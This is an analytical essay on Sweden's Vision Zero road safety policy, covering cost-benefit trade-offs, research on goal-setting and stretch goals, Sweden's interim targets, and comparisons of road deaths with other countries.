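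The defenders have a better reply when the risk falls on pedestrians and careful drivers. A skier who takes a risk mostly endangers himself, whereas a speeding driver also endangers a child crossing the road. The child has not accepted the risk and gains nothing from the driver's shorter journey. Allsop's argument is more convincing for risks people choose for themselves than for risks others impose on them.

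### Setting the goal before the compromise

In a chapter of *The Vision Zero Handbook* (Edvardsson Björnberg et al., eds., 2023), Abebe, Hansson and Edvardsson Björnberg argue that the economic objection misunderstands the policy. If road safety always took priority over everything else, a government would have to stop all traffic immediately and allow it again only where nobody could die. No supporter of Vision Zero has asked for this. Supporters accept compromises between safety and cost, but regard each one as temporary and unsatisfactory.

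The chapter distinguishes two ways of setting a goal. In economic policy, governments usually compromise before they set the goal. They would like to eliminate unemployment, but they aim for a level they think is compatible with their other economic goals. In law enforcement, governments set the goal before they compromise. They regard every manslaughter as one too many, rather than telling the police to aim for an economically optimal number. They still limit the police budget, and so accept that some manslaughters will happen. Vision Zero moves road safety from the first approach to the second.

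On this basis, the three philosophers call the claim that Vision Zero crowds out all other goals essentially a straw man. That is a little unfair to the critics, because the word "never" comes from Tingvall and Haworth's own rule. The philosophers also concede that supporters have seldom explained clearly enough how Vision Zero relates to other social goals. They defend a more moderate policy than the rule, in which an authority may trade safety against money this year as long as it does not regard the result as good enough.

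### Does the order change any decision?

With a fixed budget and a fixed list of projects, it may make no difference whether an authority sets its safety goal before or after considering costs. An authority that sets the goal first must still reject some projects, and its choices imply a rough price for preventing a death. If it builds a barrier at 60 million kronor per death prevented and rejects a tunnel at 90 million, it has acted as though preventing a death were worth between 60 and 90 million kronor, even if it calls the rejection temporary.

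A goal of zero deaths could still matter after officials reject a project as too expensive. Suppose rebuilding a junction would cost 150 million kronor and produce benefits worth 101 million. An official who relies only on cost-benefit analysis can stop there, but one who wants zero deaths still has a reason to look for a cheaper solution.

But if nobody has to return to a rejected project, calling the compromise temporary changes only the wording. Researchers could test whether the order matters by checking whether authorities with a zero goal return to rejected projects more often than other authorities do, or pay more over time to prevent a death.

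Refusing to trade lives against money can affect speed limits sooner than road design, because an authority can lower a limit without waiting for money to rebuild the road. If it sets the limit below the economically optimal speed, the refusal has changed its decision, and drivers spend more time travelling in return for the additional safety.

The order may matter less for how an authority divides its money between roads. Elvebakk observes that an authority trying to reduce the number of deaths will spend more on busy roads, where a safety measure protects more people. Travellers on quiet roads may then face a higher risk per journey. She adds that a utilitarian using cost-benefit analysis could recommend the same spending.

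### How Sweden appraises roads today

Swedish authorities still rank road projects by cost-benefit analysis, but they also consider other factors. For each larger proposal, Trafikverket usually prepares an assessment with three parts: a cost-benefit analysis, an analysis of who gains and who loses, and an analysis of how the project would affect the national transport goals. According to Trafikutskottet, planners rank investments by their net present value ratio, then consider that ratio alongside the other two analyses and any effects they could not express in money.

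Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration, includes deaths in its planning calculations along with travel time, noise and pollution. Its *Normalvärden och förbättringsåtgärder trafiksäkerhet* documents the model it uses to describe and value the safety effects of road investments and regulations. Sweden, which adopted Vision Zero, therefore still trades lives against money in routine planning, a practice that Tingvall and Haworth rejected in 1999.

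Planners need some way to weigh access, safety, health and the environment against one another to get the greatest benefit from a fixed budget, according to Trafikverket's appraisal manual, *Analysmetod och samhällsekonomiska kalkylvärden för transportsektorn* (2024). The manual adds that a project may be undesirable despite a net gain if it distributes the gains and losses unacceptably. The national plan as a whole should also not work against any of parliament's transport goals, even if a cost-benefit analysis supports it. Vision Zero can influence the choice of projects through this part of the assessment.

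Parliament's goals do not put safety above everything else either. The overall goal is a transport system that is economically efficient and sustainable in the long term. It has two goals beneath it, one for access and one for safety, the environment and health. The second includes the aim that no one should die or suffer serious injury. Governments used to add that the two goals had equal rank, but that access should mainly develop within the limits set by the second. Trafikanalys' *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026), the government transport analysis agency's annual review of the goals, notes that recent budget bills no longer include this clarification.

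Some of the projects that Sweden completes fail the economic test. Trafikanalys reports that 25 named infrastructure projects opened between October 2024 and September 2025, at a total cost of 41.9 billion kronor. Based on final costs, 13 had a positive net present value ratio and six had a negative one. For the other six, the ratio was zero, close to zero or not applicable. Together, the projects for which Trafikverket reported a ratio had an estimated net benefit of about 11.7 billion kronor.

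The six negative ratios do not show that the government paid extra for safety. It may have built some of these projects for other reasons, and some may have looked worthwhile until their costs rose. Of ten projects that opened in 2020, eight became less profitable than planned because of higher costs.

When a country raises its value of a statistical life, more safety measures pass a cost-benefit test, whether or not the country has a zero goal. Sweden raised its value by 69% in 2018. Trafikverket based the new figure on what Swedes were prepared to pay for lower risks, so the kind of calculation that Vision Zero's founders had rejected strengthened the case for safer roads.

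## Experiments and comparisons on hard numerical goals

Supporters of ambitious safety goals often appeal to goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed from experiments. They found that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than with an easy one or when told to do their best. By 1990, they had reviewed nearly 400 studies, in which people solved anagrams, did sit-ups, sewed, drilled and welded. A goal of zero deaths or injuries may be impossible to reach, so the experiments support it only if people respond to an unreachable goal as they do to a hard one.

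### Hard goals against easy ones

In a typical experiment, everyone does the same task for the same length of time, but researchers randomly assign people different goals. Some experiments compare a hard goal with an easier one. Others compare a hard, specific goal with "do your best". A 1987 meta-analysis of many such studies by Mento, Steel and Karren cites an earlier review by Locke and others, in which 84% of the studies found that harder goals led to better performance than easier ones, and 96% found that specific, hard goals worked better than vague ones. Another review it cites found positive effects on output in 21 of 22 field studies.

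These percentages measure how often the effect appeared, not how large it was. One review of goal-setting programmes found a median improvement of 11%, which is valuable to an employer but far short of eliminating a problem.

Goals work by directing people's attention, making them try harder and for longer, and prompting them to look for better methods. This happens only when people are committed to the goal, able to reach it, free of conflicting goals and given feedback on their progress. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) lists several cases in which hard goals failed to help. Goals did not improve performance when people had not adopted them, or on certain complex tasks, where a hard goal may discourage experimenting. In negotiations, hard goals improved individual results but reduced the two sides' joint profit.

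A small workplace with a zero target has particular difficulty getting useful feedback. If a building site averages one serious injury a year, and injuries occur independently, a manager who does nothing will still meet the target in about 37% of years (e⁻¹). A manager who halves the risk will meet it in about 61% of years (e⁻⁰·⁵) and miss it in the other 39%. A student trying to list nine words, by contrast, knows within a minute how well she has done. A national road authority also gets clearer feedback than the site manager, because random variation matters much less when there are hundreds of deaths a year.

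### When the goal is out of reach

Strategic Management Insight's *Locke and Latham's Five-Principle Framework for Goal Setting*, a summary on a management website, reports that Locke found a correlation of 0.82 between the difficulty of a goal and performance, as long as the goal was within people's ability. Once goals were impossible, the correlation dropped to 0.11. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that there is no such relationship.)

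The drop does not show that people stopped trying. The correlation would be close to zero if everyone with an impossible goal was already working as hard as possible, because a harder goal would change nothing. It would also be close to zero if they had all given up to the same extent. To tell these apart, researchers have to look at how much people produced.

On short tasks, people seem to keep trying. In an experiment from the 1960s, people with very hard standards kept up a high output even though they rarely met them. In *Study on setting goal difficulty for short non-recurring tasks to maximize performance*, a student thesis at Uppsala University, Linde and Scholander (2006) expected people to reject goals that were too hard, but found that they did not reject even unattainable ones. However, people have little reason to reject a goal when the task will soon be over. A zero goal lasts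 for years, and the people who work under it fail repeatedly.

*Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested the effects of stretch goals, a management term for goals that seem impossible with present methods, when people have enough time to fail. Participants ran a simulated airline for three rounds, each covering ten years. The researchers randomly assigned them either a stretch goal, equal to the profit that only the top tenth of players had reached in pilot tests, or a moderate goal, equal to the median profit. In the first experiment, 39 small teams of managers had goals of either $315 million or $60 million. In the second, 59 students played alone and earned cash bonuses for meeting their goals.

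Among the students, those with stretch goals and those with moderate goals began about equally committed to their goals (5.4 and 5.8 on a scale from 0 to 10). By the start of the third round, commitment had fallen to 4.0 in the stretch-goal group, while it was 6.1 in the moderate-goal group. The further students had fallen short, the less committed they became. Those with stretch goals were also more willing to take risks.

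Average profits did not differ reliably between stretch and moderate goals in either experiment, but profits varied much more with stretch goals. Among the managers, teams with a stretch goal had a mean profit of $144 million but a median of only $6 million, because a few teams did very well. Teams with a moderate goal had a mean and median between $112 million and $120 million. The experiments had so few participants that they could easily have missed a modest increase or decrease in average profit. The evidence that commitment declines is stronger than the evidence about profits.

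Gary and colleagues describe how a goal erodes with a simple model from earlier research. The level people really aim for, *A*, is a weighted average of the official goal, *G*, and their current performance, *P*. The weight, *c*, is their commitment to the official goal, from 0 to 1:

*A* = *cG* + (1 − *c*)*P*

For a goal of zero deaths, *G* is 0, so *A* = (1 − *c*)*P*. If a region has 200 road deaths a year and its officials' commitment is 0.75, they are in practice aiming for 50 deaths. If their commitment falls to 0.25, they are aiming for 150, even though the official goal is still zero. With no commitment, they accept 200 deaths as normal.

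A permanent zero goal might erode faster than the airline goals, since one in ten players in the pilot study had reached the stretch level. But it might erode more slowly, because players had no reason to care about 315 million dollars beyond the experiment and any bonus, whereas officials can still believe that every road death is wrong after failing to prevent one.

### Lying about a near miss

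A person who misses a goal can also claim to have met it. In each of seven rounds, Schweitzer and colleagues gave 154 students seven letters and one minute to form words from them. One group was told to do their best. Another had a goal of nine words a round, which only about a tenth of performances in a pilot study had reached. A third group had the same goal and could keep two dollars for each round in which they met it.

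The students then checked their words against a dictionary and recorded on a separate sheet whether they had formed at least nine. They put their words and this sheet in different sealed boxes, so they believed nobody could compare them. But a unique set of letters in a final round let the researchers match the two without learning anyone's name.

| Instruction | Rounds with nine valid words | Rounds claimed | Students who overstated at least once | False claims after eight valid words |
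|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do your best | 12.0% | 13.5% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Goal of nine | 13.0% | 17.7% | 22.7% | 34% |
| Goal of nine, with payment | 24.3% | 33.3% | 30.2% | 48% |

Students with a goal were more likely to lie, especially when they had just missed it. Payment seemed to increase lying further, but the difference could have been due to chance. Carelessness does not explain the pattern, because careless students would have understated their results as often as they overstated them, and the students with goals overstated theirs more often.

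An employer who saw only the claims would have overestimated how well the goals worked. Compared with students told to do their best, the paid students claimed success in 19.8 percentage points more rounds but actually succeeded in only 12.3 points more, so more than a third of the apparent improvement was false. For the unpaid goal, the claimed improvement was 4.2 points and the real one only 1.0. Even the real improvement is uncertain, since the average number of valid words did not differ significantly between the groups. The one-minute limit may partly explain this, because it left little time for the persistence that goals usually encourage.

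Most students were honest, even among those who could earn money by lying. But they were playing a word game and thought nobody could check their claims. Schweitzer and colleagues accept that goals may not increase dishonesty much where others can see the results. Road deaths are hard to conceal because police and hospitals record them, but a strained back on a building site is easier to leave out of the figures. Under a zero target, a site with a single minor injury has narrowly missed its goal, like a student who was one word short.

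A company that sets a zero target every year gives its managers one hard goal after another. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes a later experiment in which 159 undergraduates performed a series of tasks for money. High goals led more of them to cheat, and the researchers linked consecutive high goals to mental depletion and weaker self-control.

### The dispute over side effects

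In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) drew a general warning from such findings. They agreed that hundreds of studies showed that specific, challenging goals can improve performance, but argued that managers prescribe them too often. They wrote that demanding goals can inhibit learning, distort people's attitudes to risk and reduce their interest in the work itself.

The American retailer Sears seems to be a real-world example. In the early 1990s, it set difficult goals for the service advisers in its car workshops. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, Californian regulators found that the workshops had made unnecessary repairs 90% of the time, and the company's chairman admitted that its goal-setting had created an environment in which "mistakes did occur".

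Locke and Latham replied the same year in "Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?" Scandals are indeed poor evidence of how often goals cause harm, because few people write case studies of companies that set difficult goals and had no scandal. Gary and colleagues also criticize advocates of stretch goals for the same selectivity, because they collect success stories and leave out the companies that tried them and failed.

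Goal-setting theory can also explain many of the failures as cases where the goals did not meet its conditions. For example, an employee who must sell more repairs and also treat customers honestly has conflicting goals. This explanation is a better defense of the theory than of the practice, because an employer deciding whether to adopt a zero target needs to know what happens under ordinary managers, who may not meet the conditions either.

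In *The paradox of stretch goals*, Sitkin, See and colleagues (2011) examined which organisations can benefit from seemingly impossible goals, and concluded that those least able to bear the risk are the most tempted to set them. See, Miller and Sitkin (2023) reviewed the research for health care managers in *Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* They concluded that an organisation needs both strong recent performance, which gives people confidence, and slack resources to spend on pursuing the goal. Without both, they wrote, stretch goals tend to be "demotivating and destructive". About half of the respondents to their national survey said that their employer had used a stretch goal in the past 12 months.

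By this reasoning, a road authority with falling deaths and money to spend is a good candidate for a zero goal, and a mining company that is cutting costs after a run of fatal accidents is a poor one, though the company may feel a greater need to announce something. The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and a reading of earlier studies. Nobody has shown that zero goals in particular succeed in the first kind of organisation and fail in the second.

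### Road authorities with numerical targets

Evidence from road authorities is more directly relevant, though their targets were not assigned at random. Elvik (1993) compared the road safety performance of Norwegian counties that had quantified targets with that of counties that had only qualitative ones, in 1982–1985 and 1986–1989. Counties with quantified targets did better at reducing their accident rate per kilometre, and those with highly ambitious quantified targets did best.

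The result agrees with the laboratory experiments, but Norway had only 19 counties, and they chose their own approach to safety. A county whose politicians cared about accidents may have been more likely both to set an ambitious target and to rebuild dangerous junctions. Some counties may also have set ambitious targets after a few years that were unusually bad by chance. Their accident rates would probably have fallen even if the targets had no effect, because the next few years were likely to be closer to normal.

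Wong and colleagues (2006) compared road deaths before and after 14 countries set road safety targets between 1981 and 1999. Overall, deaths were significantly lower afterwards. Allsop, Sze and Wong revised some of the numerical estimates in 2011, but the main conclusion stood. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, concluded in 2008 that countries with quantitative targets do better than those without.

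Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as climate or city layout, but not of changes that happen at about the same time as the target. Wong and colleagues suggest that targets raise concern about road safety, encourage better strategies and secure enough money. But the concern could come first, and lead a government to set a target, hire more traffic police and build barriers in the same year. Deaths would then fall after the target even if the target did nothing. A stronger test would use countries that had to adopt a target for outside reasons, whether or not their politicians had become more interested in safety.

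Managers may also avoid exceeding a target for fear of getting a harder one next time, as Bevan and Hood described in a 2006 study of the English health service, which rewarded and punished managers according to their results. A target of zero avoids this problem because no harder target exists, but interim targets can still cause it. Swedish road safety work has no such rewards and punishments, and in the Swedish public sector a missed goal is often a reason to provide more money. A Swedish official therefore has less to gain from manipulating the figures than a site manager whose bonus depends on them.

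### From a hard number to zero

The evidence from road authorities mostly concerns goals like Sweden's interim targets. Elvik's comparison ended eight years before Sweden adopted Vision Zero, and Wong and colleagues' comparison ended two years after. In 2008, Elvik listed seven conditions for successful road safety targets, including that a target should be challenging but achievable in principle. A 50% reduction in eleven years can meet that condition, but zero may not. Together with the laboratory results, these studies give governments some reason to set demanding interim targets, but they do not show whether governments should also adopt zero as a permanent, overarching goal.

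The experiments are more worrying for a zero target at work, especially if managers' pay depends on it. They suggest that people become less committed to a goal after missing it repeatedly, and that some people lie when they narrowly miss one. Both problems may be smaller for a zero vision, which has no set date when everyone has failed and no bonus to lose, but neither Gary and colleagues nor Schweitzer and colleagues tested such a goal. Their participants were also trying to produce more profit or more words, whereas people with a zero goal are trying to prevent rare events that others may cause.

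An experiment closer to the question would give typists one of three goals for each day's work: no errors, at most two errors, or as few as possible. After several weeks, the researchers would compare how many errors each group had made and how many it had reported. They would also compare how carefully the typists worked after the first error of the day, when those with a goal of zero had already failed. If those typists became careless, a low non-zero goal would be better for a site that judges its managers by the year. There would be much less reason to fear that a goal of zero makes people give up if they stayed as careful as before.

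Even that experiment would provide little evidence on whether a zero goal leads a government to build different roads. *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems*, an article on European water policy, claims that Vision Zero has promoted new safety solutions and reduced severe injuries more than goals based on what was already known to be possible would have. Testing this claim requires estimating what would have happened in Sweden without the zero goal, by comparing it with countries that did not have one.

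## Sweden's road deaths since 1997 compared with similar countries

Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997, the year parliament adopted Vision Zero. It had 203 in 2025, the fewest in any year since the Second World War, according to the official road injury statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). That is a fall of 62%, or about 3.4% a year. But Swedish road deaths were already falling before 1997, and they have since fallen in many other rich countries, so the decline alone doesn't show how much of it is due to Vision Zero.

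### An uneven fall

Swedish road deaths peaked at 1,313 in both 1965 and 1966, according to the International Transport Forum's country profile, *Road Safety Report 2021*. They have fallen since then, but much faster in some periods than in others.

| Period | Deaths in first year | Deaths in last year | Average change per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1966–1997 | 1,313 | 541 | −2.8% |
| 1997–2000 | 541 | 591 | +3.0% |
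| 2000–2010 | 591 | 266 | −7.7% |
| 2010–2025 | 266 | 203 | −1.8% |

Deaths rose in the first three years of Vision Zero, and nearly all the decline came in the decade after that. Progress then slowed so much that the government relaunched the policy in 2016.

The official definition of a road death also became slightly narrower after 1997. According to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025 Kvalitetsdeklaration* (2026), the official number included suicides and people who died of illness in traffic from 1994 to 2002, suicides but not deaths from illness from 2003 to 2009, and neither since 2010. Suicides on the roads averaged 28 a year between 2010 and 2024. Adding 28 to the 2025 figure gives 231 deaths, which makes the fall since 1997 about 57%, or 3.0% a year. The narrower definition also exaggerates the improvement between 2000 and 2010, though most of that improvement would remain without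 it.

### Chance in a yearly count

The number of road deaths would vary from year to year even if the danger on the roads stayed the same. When deaths occur independently, the standard deviation of the yearly count is roughly the square root of its average, or 14 for an average of about 200. The count would then fall within 28 of the average in about 95 years out of 100.

Swedish road deaths fell from 213 in 2024 to 203 in 2025. Both numbers vary by chance, and the standard deviation of the difference between them is about 20 (√(213 + 203)), twice the size of the fall. Even if the roads were equally safe in both years, the totals would differ by ten or more about 60% of the time. The 2025 total is a record low, but it is only one below the 204 deaths in 2020, so the record could also be due to chance.

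Sweden had 204, 210, 227, 229, 213 and 203 road deaths in the years 2020 to 2025. These counts vary slightly less than expected from chance alone, so they are compatible with no change in the underlying risk. The fall from 541 deaths in 1997 to 203 in 2025 is about 12 times the standard deviation of the difference, which is too large to be explained by chance.

The square-root rule gives the minimum variation to expect from year to year, because one crash can kill several people and a warm summer or an icy winter affects the whole country at once. In 2018, 324 people died, compared with an average of 263 over the previous four years. Under that rule, the 2018 figure is nearly four standard deviations above the average, too far to attribute to chance. Deaths fell to 221 in 2019.

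### The interim targets

Sweden has set four interim targets for road deaths under Vision Zero. It missed the first two and met the third.

| Target year | Maximum deaths | Outcome | Met? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 2000 | 400 | 591 | No |
| 2007 | 268 (half the 1996 number) | about 440 (average for 2006–2008) | No |
| 2020 | 220 | 204 | Yes |
| 2030 | 133 | 203 in 2025 | Not yet due |

After Sweden missed its 2007 target, parliament set a new one in 2009 that did not make up the shortfall. It called for halving deaths from the 2006–2008 average by 2020, to no more than 220. The required pace was only a little slower than before, 5.2% a year instead of 6.1%, but the starting point was much higher. If Sweden had met the 2007 target and kept to the original pace, the limit for 2020 would have been about 118. Rosencrantz saw this weakness in a goal without a deadline.

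The pandemic helped Sweden meet the 2020 target. Traffic was 7% lower than in 2019 and deaths fell by nearly 8%, so ITF reports the same rate for both years, 2.6 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres. At that rate, with as much traffic as in 2019, about 220 people would have died, which was the target's limit. The pandemic does not explain the longer fall, because deaths in 2019 were already only one above the limit. Sweden missed the European Union's stricter target of halving road deaths between 2010 and 2020, which for Sweden would have meant no more than 133 deaths.

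The Swedish government has now adopted the same number as its limit for 2030, calculated as half the average annual road deaths for 2017–2019. Deaths were exceptionally high in 2018, and without that year the limit would have been 118.

Sweden must cut road deaths by about 8% a year to get from 203 to 133 in five years. In April 2026, when the preliminary count for 2025 was 208, Trafikanalys put the required cut at 8.6% a year. It saw little reason to expect success because the three-year average had barely moved for several years. ITF's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives validated figures for both 2014 and 2024 for 35 countries, and none of them averaged a fall of 8% a year over that decade. Lithuania came closest, at 7.4%. Sweden's road deaths fell by nearly 8% a year between 2000 and 2010, partly because of the change in the statistics.

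### Eight countries

Norway and Denmark adopted zero goals in 2000, and Finland did so in 2001. The European Union's aim of zero road deaths by 2050, set in 2018, covers the Netherlands and Spain. The US federal government made zero its long-term goal in 2022. The United Kingdom had no national zero goal for most of the period.

The 2014 and 2024 figures below come from ITF. Most of the 1997 figures come from SYDOS's *Number of persons killed in road traffic accidents*, a table of United Nations (UN) data on a Czech statistics site. The 1997 British figure comes from Eurostat (2000), the European Union's statistical office, because the UN figure appears to leave out Northern Ireland. Comparable counts for Norway and the United States start in 2014.

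| Country | Deaths 1997 | Deaths 2014 | Deaths 2024 | Change 1997–2024 | Change 2014–2024 | Deaths per 100,000 people, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sweden | 541 | 270 | 213 | −61% | −21% | 2.0 |
| Norway | – | 147 | 87 | – | −41% | 1.6 |
| Denmark | 489 | 182 | 145 | −70% | −20% | 2.4 |
| Finland | 438 | 229 | 170 | −61% | −26% | 3.0 |
| Netherlands | 1,163 | 570 | 675 | −42% | +18% | 3.8 |
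| United Kingdom | 3,741 | 1,854 | 1,671 | −55% | −10% | 2.4 |
| Spain | 5,604 | 1,688 | 1,785 | −68% | +6% | 3.7 |
| United States | – | 32,744 | 39,345 | – | +20% | 11.6 |

(The rates for Finland, the Netherlands and Spain are calculated from populations of about 5.6, 17.9 and 48.6 million.)

Since 1997, road deaths have fallen by a larger proportion in Denmark and Spain than in Sweden, by the same proportion in Finland, and by a smaller proportion in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The Dutch fall is probably larger than 42%, because only the 2024 figure includes deaths that the police missed. According to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*, the Dutch police miss 10–15% of deaths. If they missed the same share in 1997, deaths have fallen by about half.

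Results from the past decade look more favourable to zero goals. The four Nordic countries, which adopted theirs early, each cut road deaths by at least a fifth, and none of the other four countries did. But the Nordic countries are neighbours with similar incomes, laws and cars, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Lithuania and Korea, which started with much higher death rates, cut deaths by about half over the same ten years.

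Norway adopted its goal three years after Sweden and has since overtaken it. *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019* (Elvik and Høye, 2022) reports a 68.6% fall in deaths over those years, based on a trend line fitted to the yearly counts. Swedish deaths fell by 63% over the same period. Norway had the lowest death rate of all countries in the ITF's database in nine of the ten years to 2024.

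Norwegian road deaths rose 28% in 2025, from 87 to 111. The rate was then about 2.0 per 100,000 people, just above Sweden's 1.9. Much of the increase may be chance. With counts this small, two years would differ by 24 or more deaths about 9% of the time even if the danger had not changed. Norway had 110 deaths in 2023, so the low figure for 2024 may have been the unusual one.

The United States has nearly six times as many road deaths per inhabitant as Sweden. Americans drive much more, and per kilometre the difference is about threefold, with 7.8 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres in 2023 against Sweden's 2.6 in 2024. In 1990 the rates were much closer, at 14 in the United States and 12 in Sweden, according to Arcanum's *Number of persons dying in road accidents per 100 million vehicle-kilometers*, a table in a Hungarian online almanac. American roads have become safer since then, but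 far more slowly than Sweden's. The US federal goal of zero road deaths is too recent to explain any of the difference.

### Looking for an effect of the policy

If Vision Zero worked, Sweden should have had fewer road deaths after 1997 than its earlier record and the experience of similar countries would suggest. A simple test is to compare how fast deaths fell before and after 1997 in countries for which Eurostat has figures back to 1990.

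| Country | Deaths 1990 | Fall per year, 1990–1997 | Fall per year, 1997–2024 | Slowdown (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sweden | 772 | 5.0% | 3.4% | 1.6 |
| Finland | 649 | 5.5% | 3.4% | 2.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5,402 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| Netherlands | 1,376 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.4 |

Progress slowed in all four countries, but less in Sweden than in Finland or the United Kingdom, which had been improving at about the same pace as Sweden before 1997. A decline half a percentage point a year faster would mean about 13% fewer deaths after 27 years.

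But the change in the Swedish statistics is enough to remove the advantage. The 1997 count includes suicides, which the 1990 count excludes. If 28 of the 541 deaths in 1997 were suicides, deaths from accidents fell by 5.7% a year before the policy and by 3.2% a year after it. That would be a slowdown of 2.5 percentage points, more than in any of the other three countries. The apparent effect is therefore not strong evidence, because it depends on how officials classified 28 deaths.

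The choice of start year also affects the comparison, because rebuilding roads takes years. In a timeline by Trafikverket (2010), the first "2+1" road, with three lanes and a middle lane that alternates between the two directions, dates from 1998, and speed cameras from 2007. It would therefore be unfair to expect results by 2000, and the rapid fall in deaths over the following decade is consistent with a delayed effect. Between 2000 and 2024, deaths fell by 64% in Sweden, more than in Finland (57%) but less than in Spain (69%) and Denmark (71%). A delay of unknown length also makes it hard to refute the claim that the policy worked, since a supporter can choose a start year just before deaths begin to fall.

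Sweden's low starting point may hide some of the policy's effect, because a country that has already dealt with its most dangerous junctions and drunkest drivers may find it harder to cut deaths by another 10%. In 1997, Sweden had 6 road deaths per 100,000 people, Norway had 7, and Denmark and Finland each had 9, according to Statistics Norway's *Road traffic accidents involving personal injury* (2007). The European Transport Safety Council's *How far from Zero?* (2009) described Sweden as the safest Nordic country but the slowest to improve among the large ones, with Denmark improving fastest.

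Countries that began with death rates similar to Sweden's are a better comparison. In 1994, the death rate per 100,000 people was 6.3 in Great Britain, 6.6 in Norway and 6.7 in Sweden, according to Arcanum's *Number of persons dying in road act per 100,000 inhabitants*. In 2024 it was 2.4 in the United Kingdom, 1.6 in Norway and 2.0 in Sweden. Norway and Sweden, which had zero goals, therefore reduced their rates more than Britain, which did not. This is probably the most favourable comparison for Vision Zero, but it involves only three countries, and British deaths fell by more than half without a zero goal. They fell further in 2025, to 1,556 in Great Britain, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, provisional results* (2026).

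Comparisons between countries can also miss an effect because policies spread, and Sweden stands out less from countries that have learned from it. Norway and Denmark copied the Swedish goal within three years, and the Netherlands developed a similar approach to road design in the 1990s without using the word "zero". Carmakers sell the same models across Europe, so if the Swedish goal led Volvo to build a safer car, British drivers benefited as well.

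The synthetic control method would be a more careful test. Researchers would compare Sweden's death rate with a weighted average of other countries' rates, with the weights chosen to match Sweden's rate as closely as possible in the years before 1997. If Sweden then does much better than the average, and no other country does equally well against its own average when researchers treat it as the one that changed its policy, the policy is a plausible cause. Nobody appears to have published such a study of Vision Zero. It would be difficult because the countries most like Sweden soon adopted zero goals of their own.

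The closest substitute is a study of Norway, *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach to road safety management?* (Elvik and Nævestad, 2023). Elvik and Nævestad defined simple measures of the main elements of the Safe System approach, the family of policies that includes Vision Zero, and used regression models to relate them to yearly changes in the number of people killed or seriously injured. The results matched the theory's predictions, and they concluded that the approach had very probably brought a larger improvement than Norway would otherwise have had.

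That conclusion is stronger than the method supports, and the researchers themselves say that their models do not justify a causal interpretation. In a single country over time, safer cars, better roads and stricter enforcement tend to improve together, so it is hard to separate their effects from one another or from the approach meant to unite them. The study also concerns a whole system of safety management, which a country could run with a goal of halving deaths every ten years instead of a zero target.

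### What the death count leaves out

A working group identifies suicides among Sweden's road deaths and removes them from the total, but the government's target for railways includes them. In 2025, 74 of the 96 people who died on the railways had killed themselves, so meeting that target depends mainly on preventing suicide. The argument for excluding suicides from road deaths is that they are not accidents. However, Vision Zero requires system designers to act whatever the road user did wrong, and a median barrier also stops a driver who steers towards a lorry on purpose. The authorities and organisations that coordinate Swedish road safety have agreed on a separate target for preventing suicide.

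Serious injuries are a larger omission, because the zero goal covers them as well as deaths. The police count of severely injured people fell from 1,597 in 2024 to 1,529 in 2025, but the police never hear about most such injuries. In 2014 the police recorded 2,395 severely injured people, while hospitals kept 8,101 people for at least 24 hours after traffic accidents.

| Road users, 2014 | Severely injured, police count | In hospital for at least 24 hours | Police count as share of hospital count |
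|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car occupants | 1,520 | 2,335 | 65% |
| Motorcyclists and moped riders | 361 | 1,799 | 20% |
| Pedestrians | 232 | 617 | 38% |
| Cyclists | 239 | 3,164 | 8% |

Most injured cyclists are missing from the police figures because many fall without hitting anyone, and nobody calls the police. An authority relying on the police count would conclude that car occupants had by far the most severe injuries, even though more cyclists than car occupants needed hospital care.

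Sweden therefore uses a medical definition of serious injury in its safety work. A person counts as seriously injured if the injury causes a permanent impairment of at least 1%, on a scale where losing the outer joint of a ring finger counts as 2% and total paralysis as 100%. To avoid a long wait for the figures, analysts estimate the number of seriously injured people from the risk that each type of injury will cause permanent impairment.

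On this measure, 4,600 people were seriously injured in 2024, more than the year before, according to Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025). The limit for 2030 is 2,800. Injuries among car occupants have been declining slowly, but those among cyclists, who in Trafikverket's count include electric scooter riders, have risen sharply since 2021. Trafikverket thinks a new law on reporting injuries probably explains part of the increase. Even so, Sweden's road deaths have fallen in recent years without clear progress on serious injuries.

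Deaths have also fallen more than serious injuries in other countries. In Norway, Elvik and Høye found that serious injuries fell by 50.5% between 2000 and 2019, well short of the fall in deaths. In Great Britain, deaths fell by 3% in 2025 while the number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 4%. Safer cars and lower speeds may turn some deaths into serious injuries, which raises the injury count even though the outcome is better. Better reporting can also raise the number of recorded injuries when no more people are being hurt.

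Even the 4,600 does not include pedestrians who slip or trip. In official statistics, a road traffic accident must involve at least one moving vehicle, so a woman who breaks her hip on an icy pavement is not a road casualty. Trafikverket nevertheless describes such falls as the most common cause of serious injury in the road environment. They have a separate target from road traffic, although the same municipality may be responsible for both the pavement and the street beside it.

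## Which road measures saved lives, and what the zero goal had to do with them

Sweden's death count alone does not establish the effect of Vision Zero. Researchers can judge a single measure more directly by comparing the same roads before and after a change. But a measure that saved lives is evidence that the zero goal saved lives only if Sweden would otherwise have introduced the measure later or not at all.

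### Speeds a body can survive

Vision Zero ties speed limits to the crash forces a human body can tolerate. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car has four times as much energy at 60 km/h as it does at 30 km/h. How much of that energy reaches people depends on the type of collision, so Tingvall and Haworth proposed a separate maximum speed for each type in their 1999 paper.

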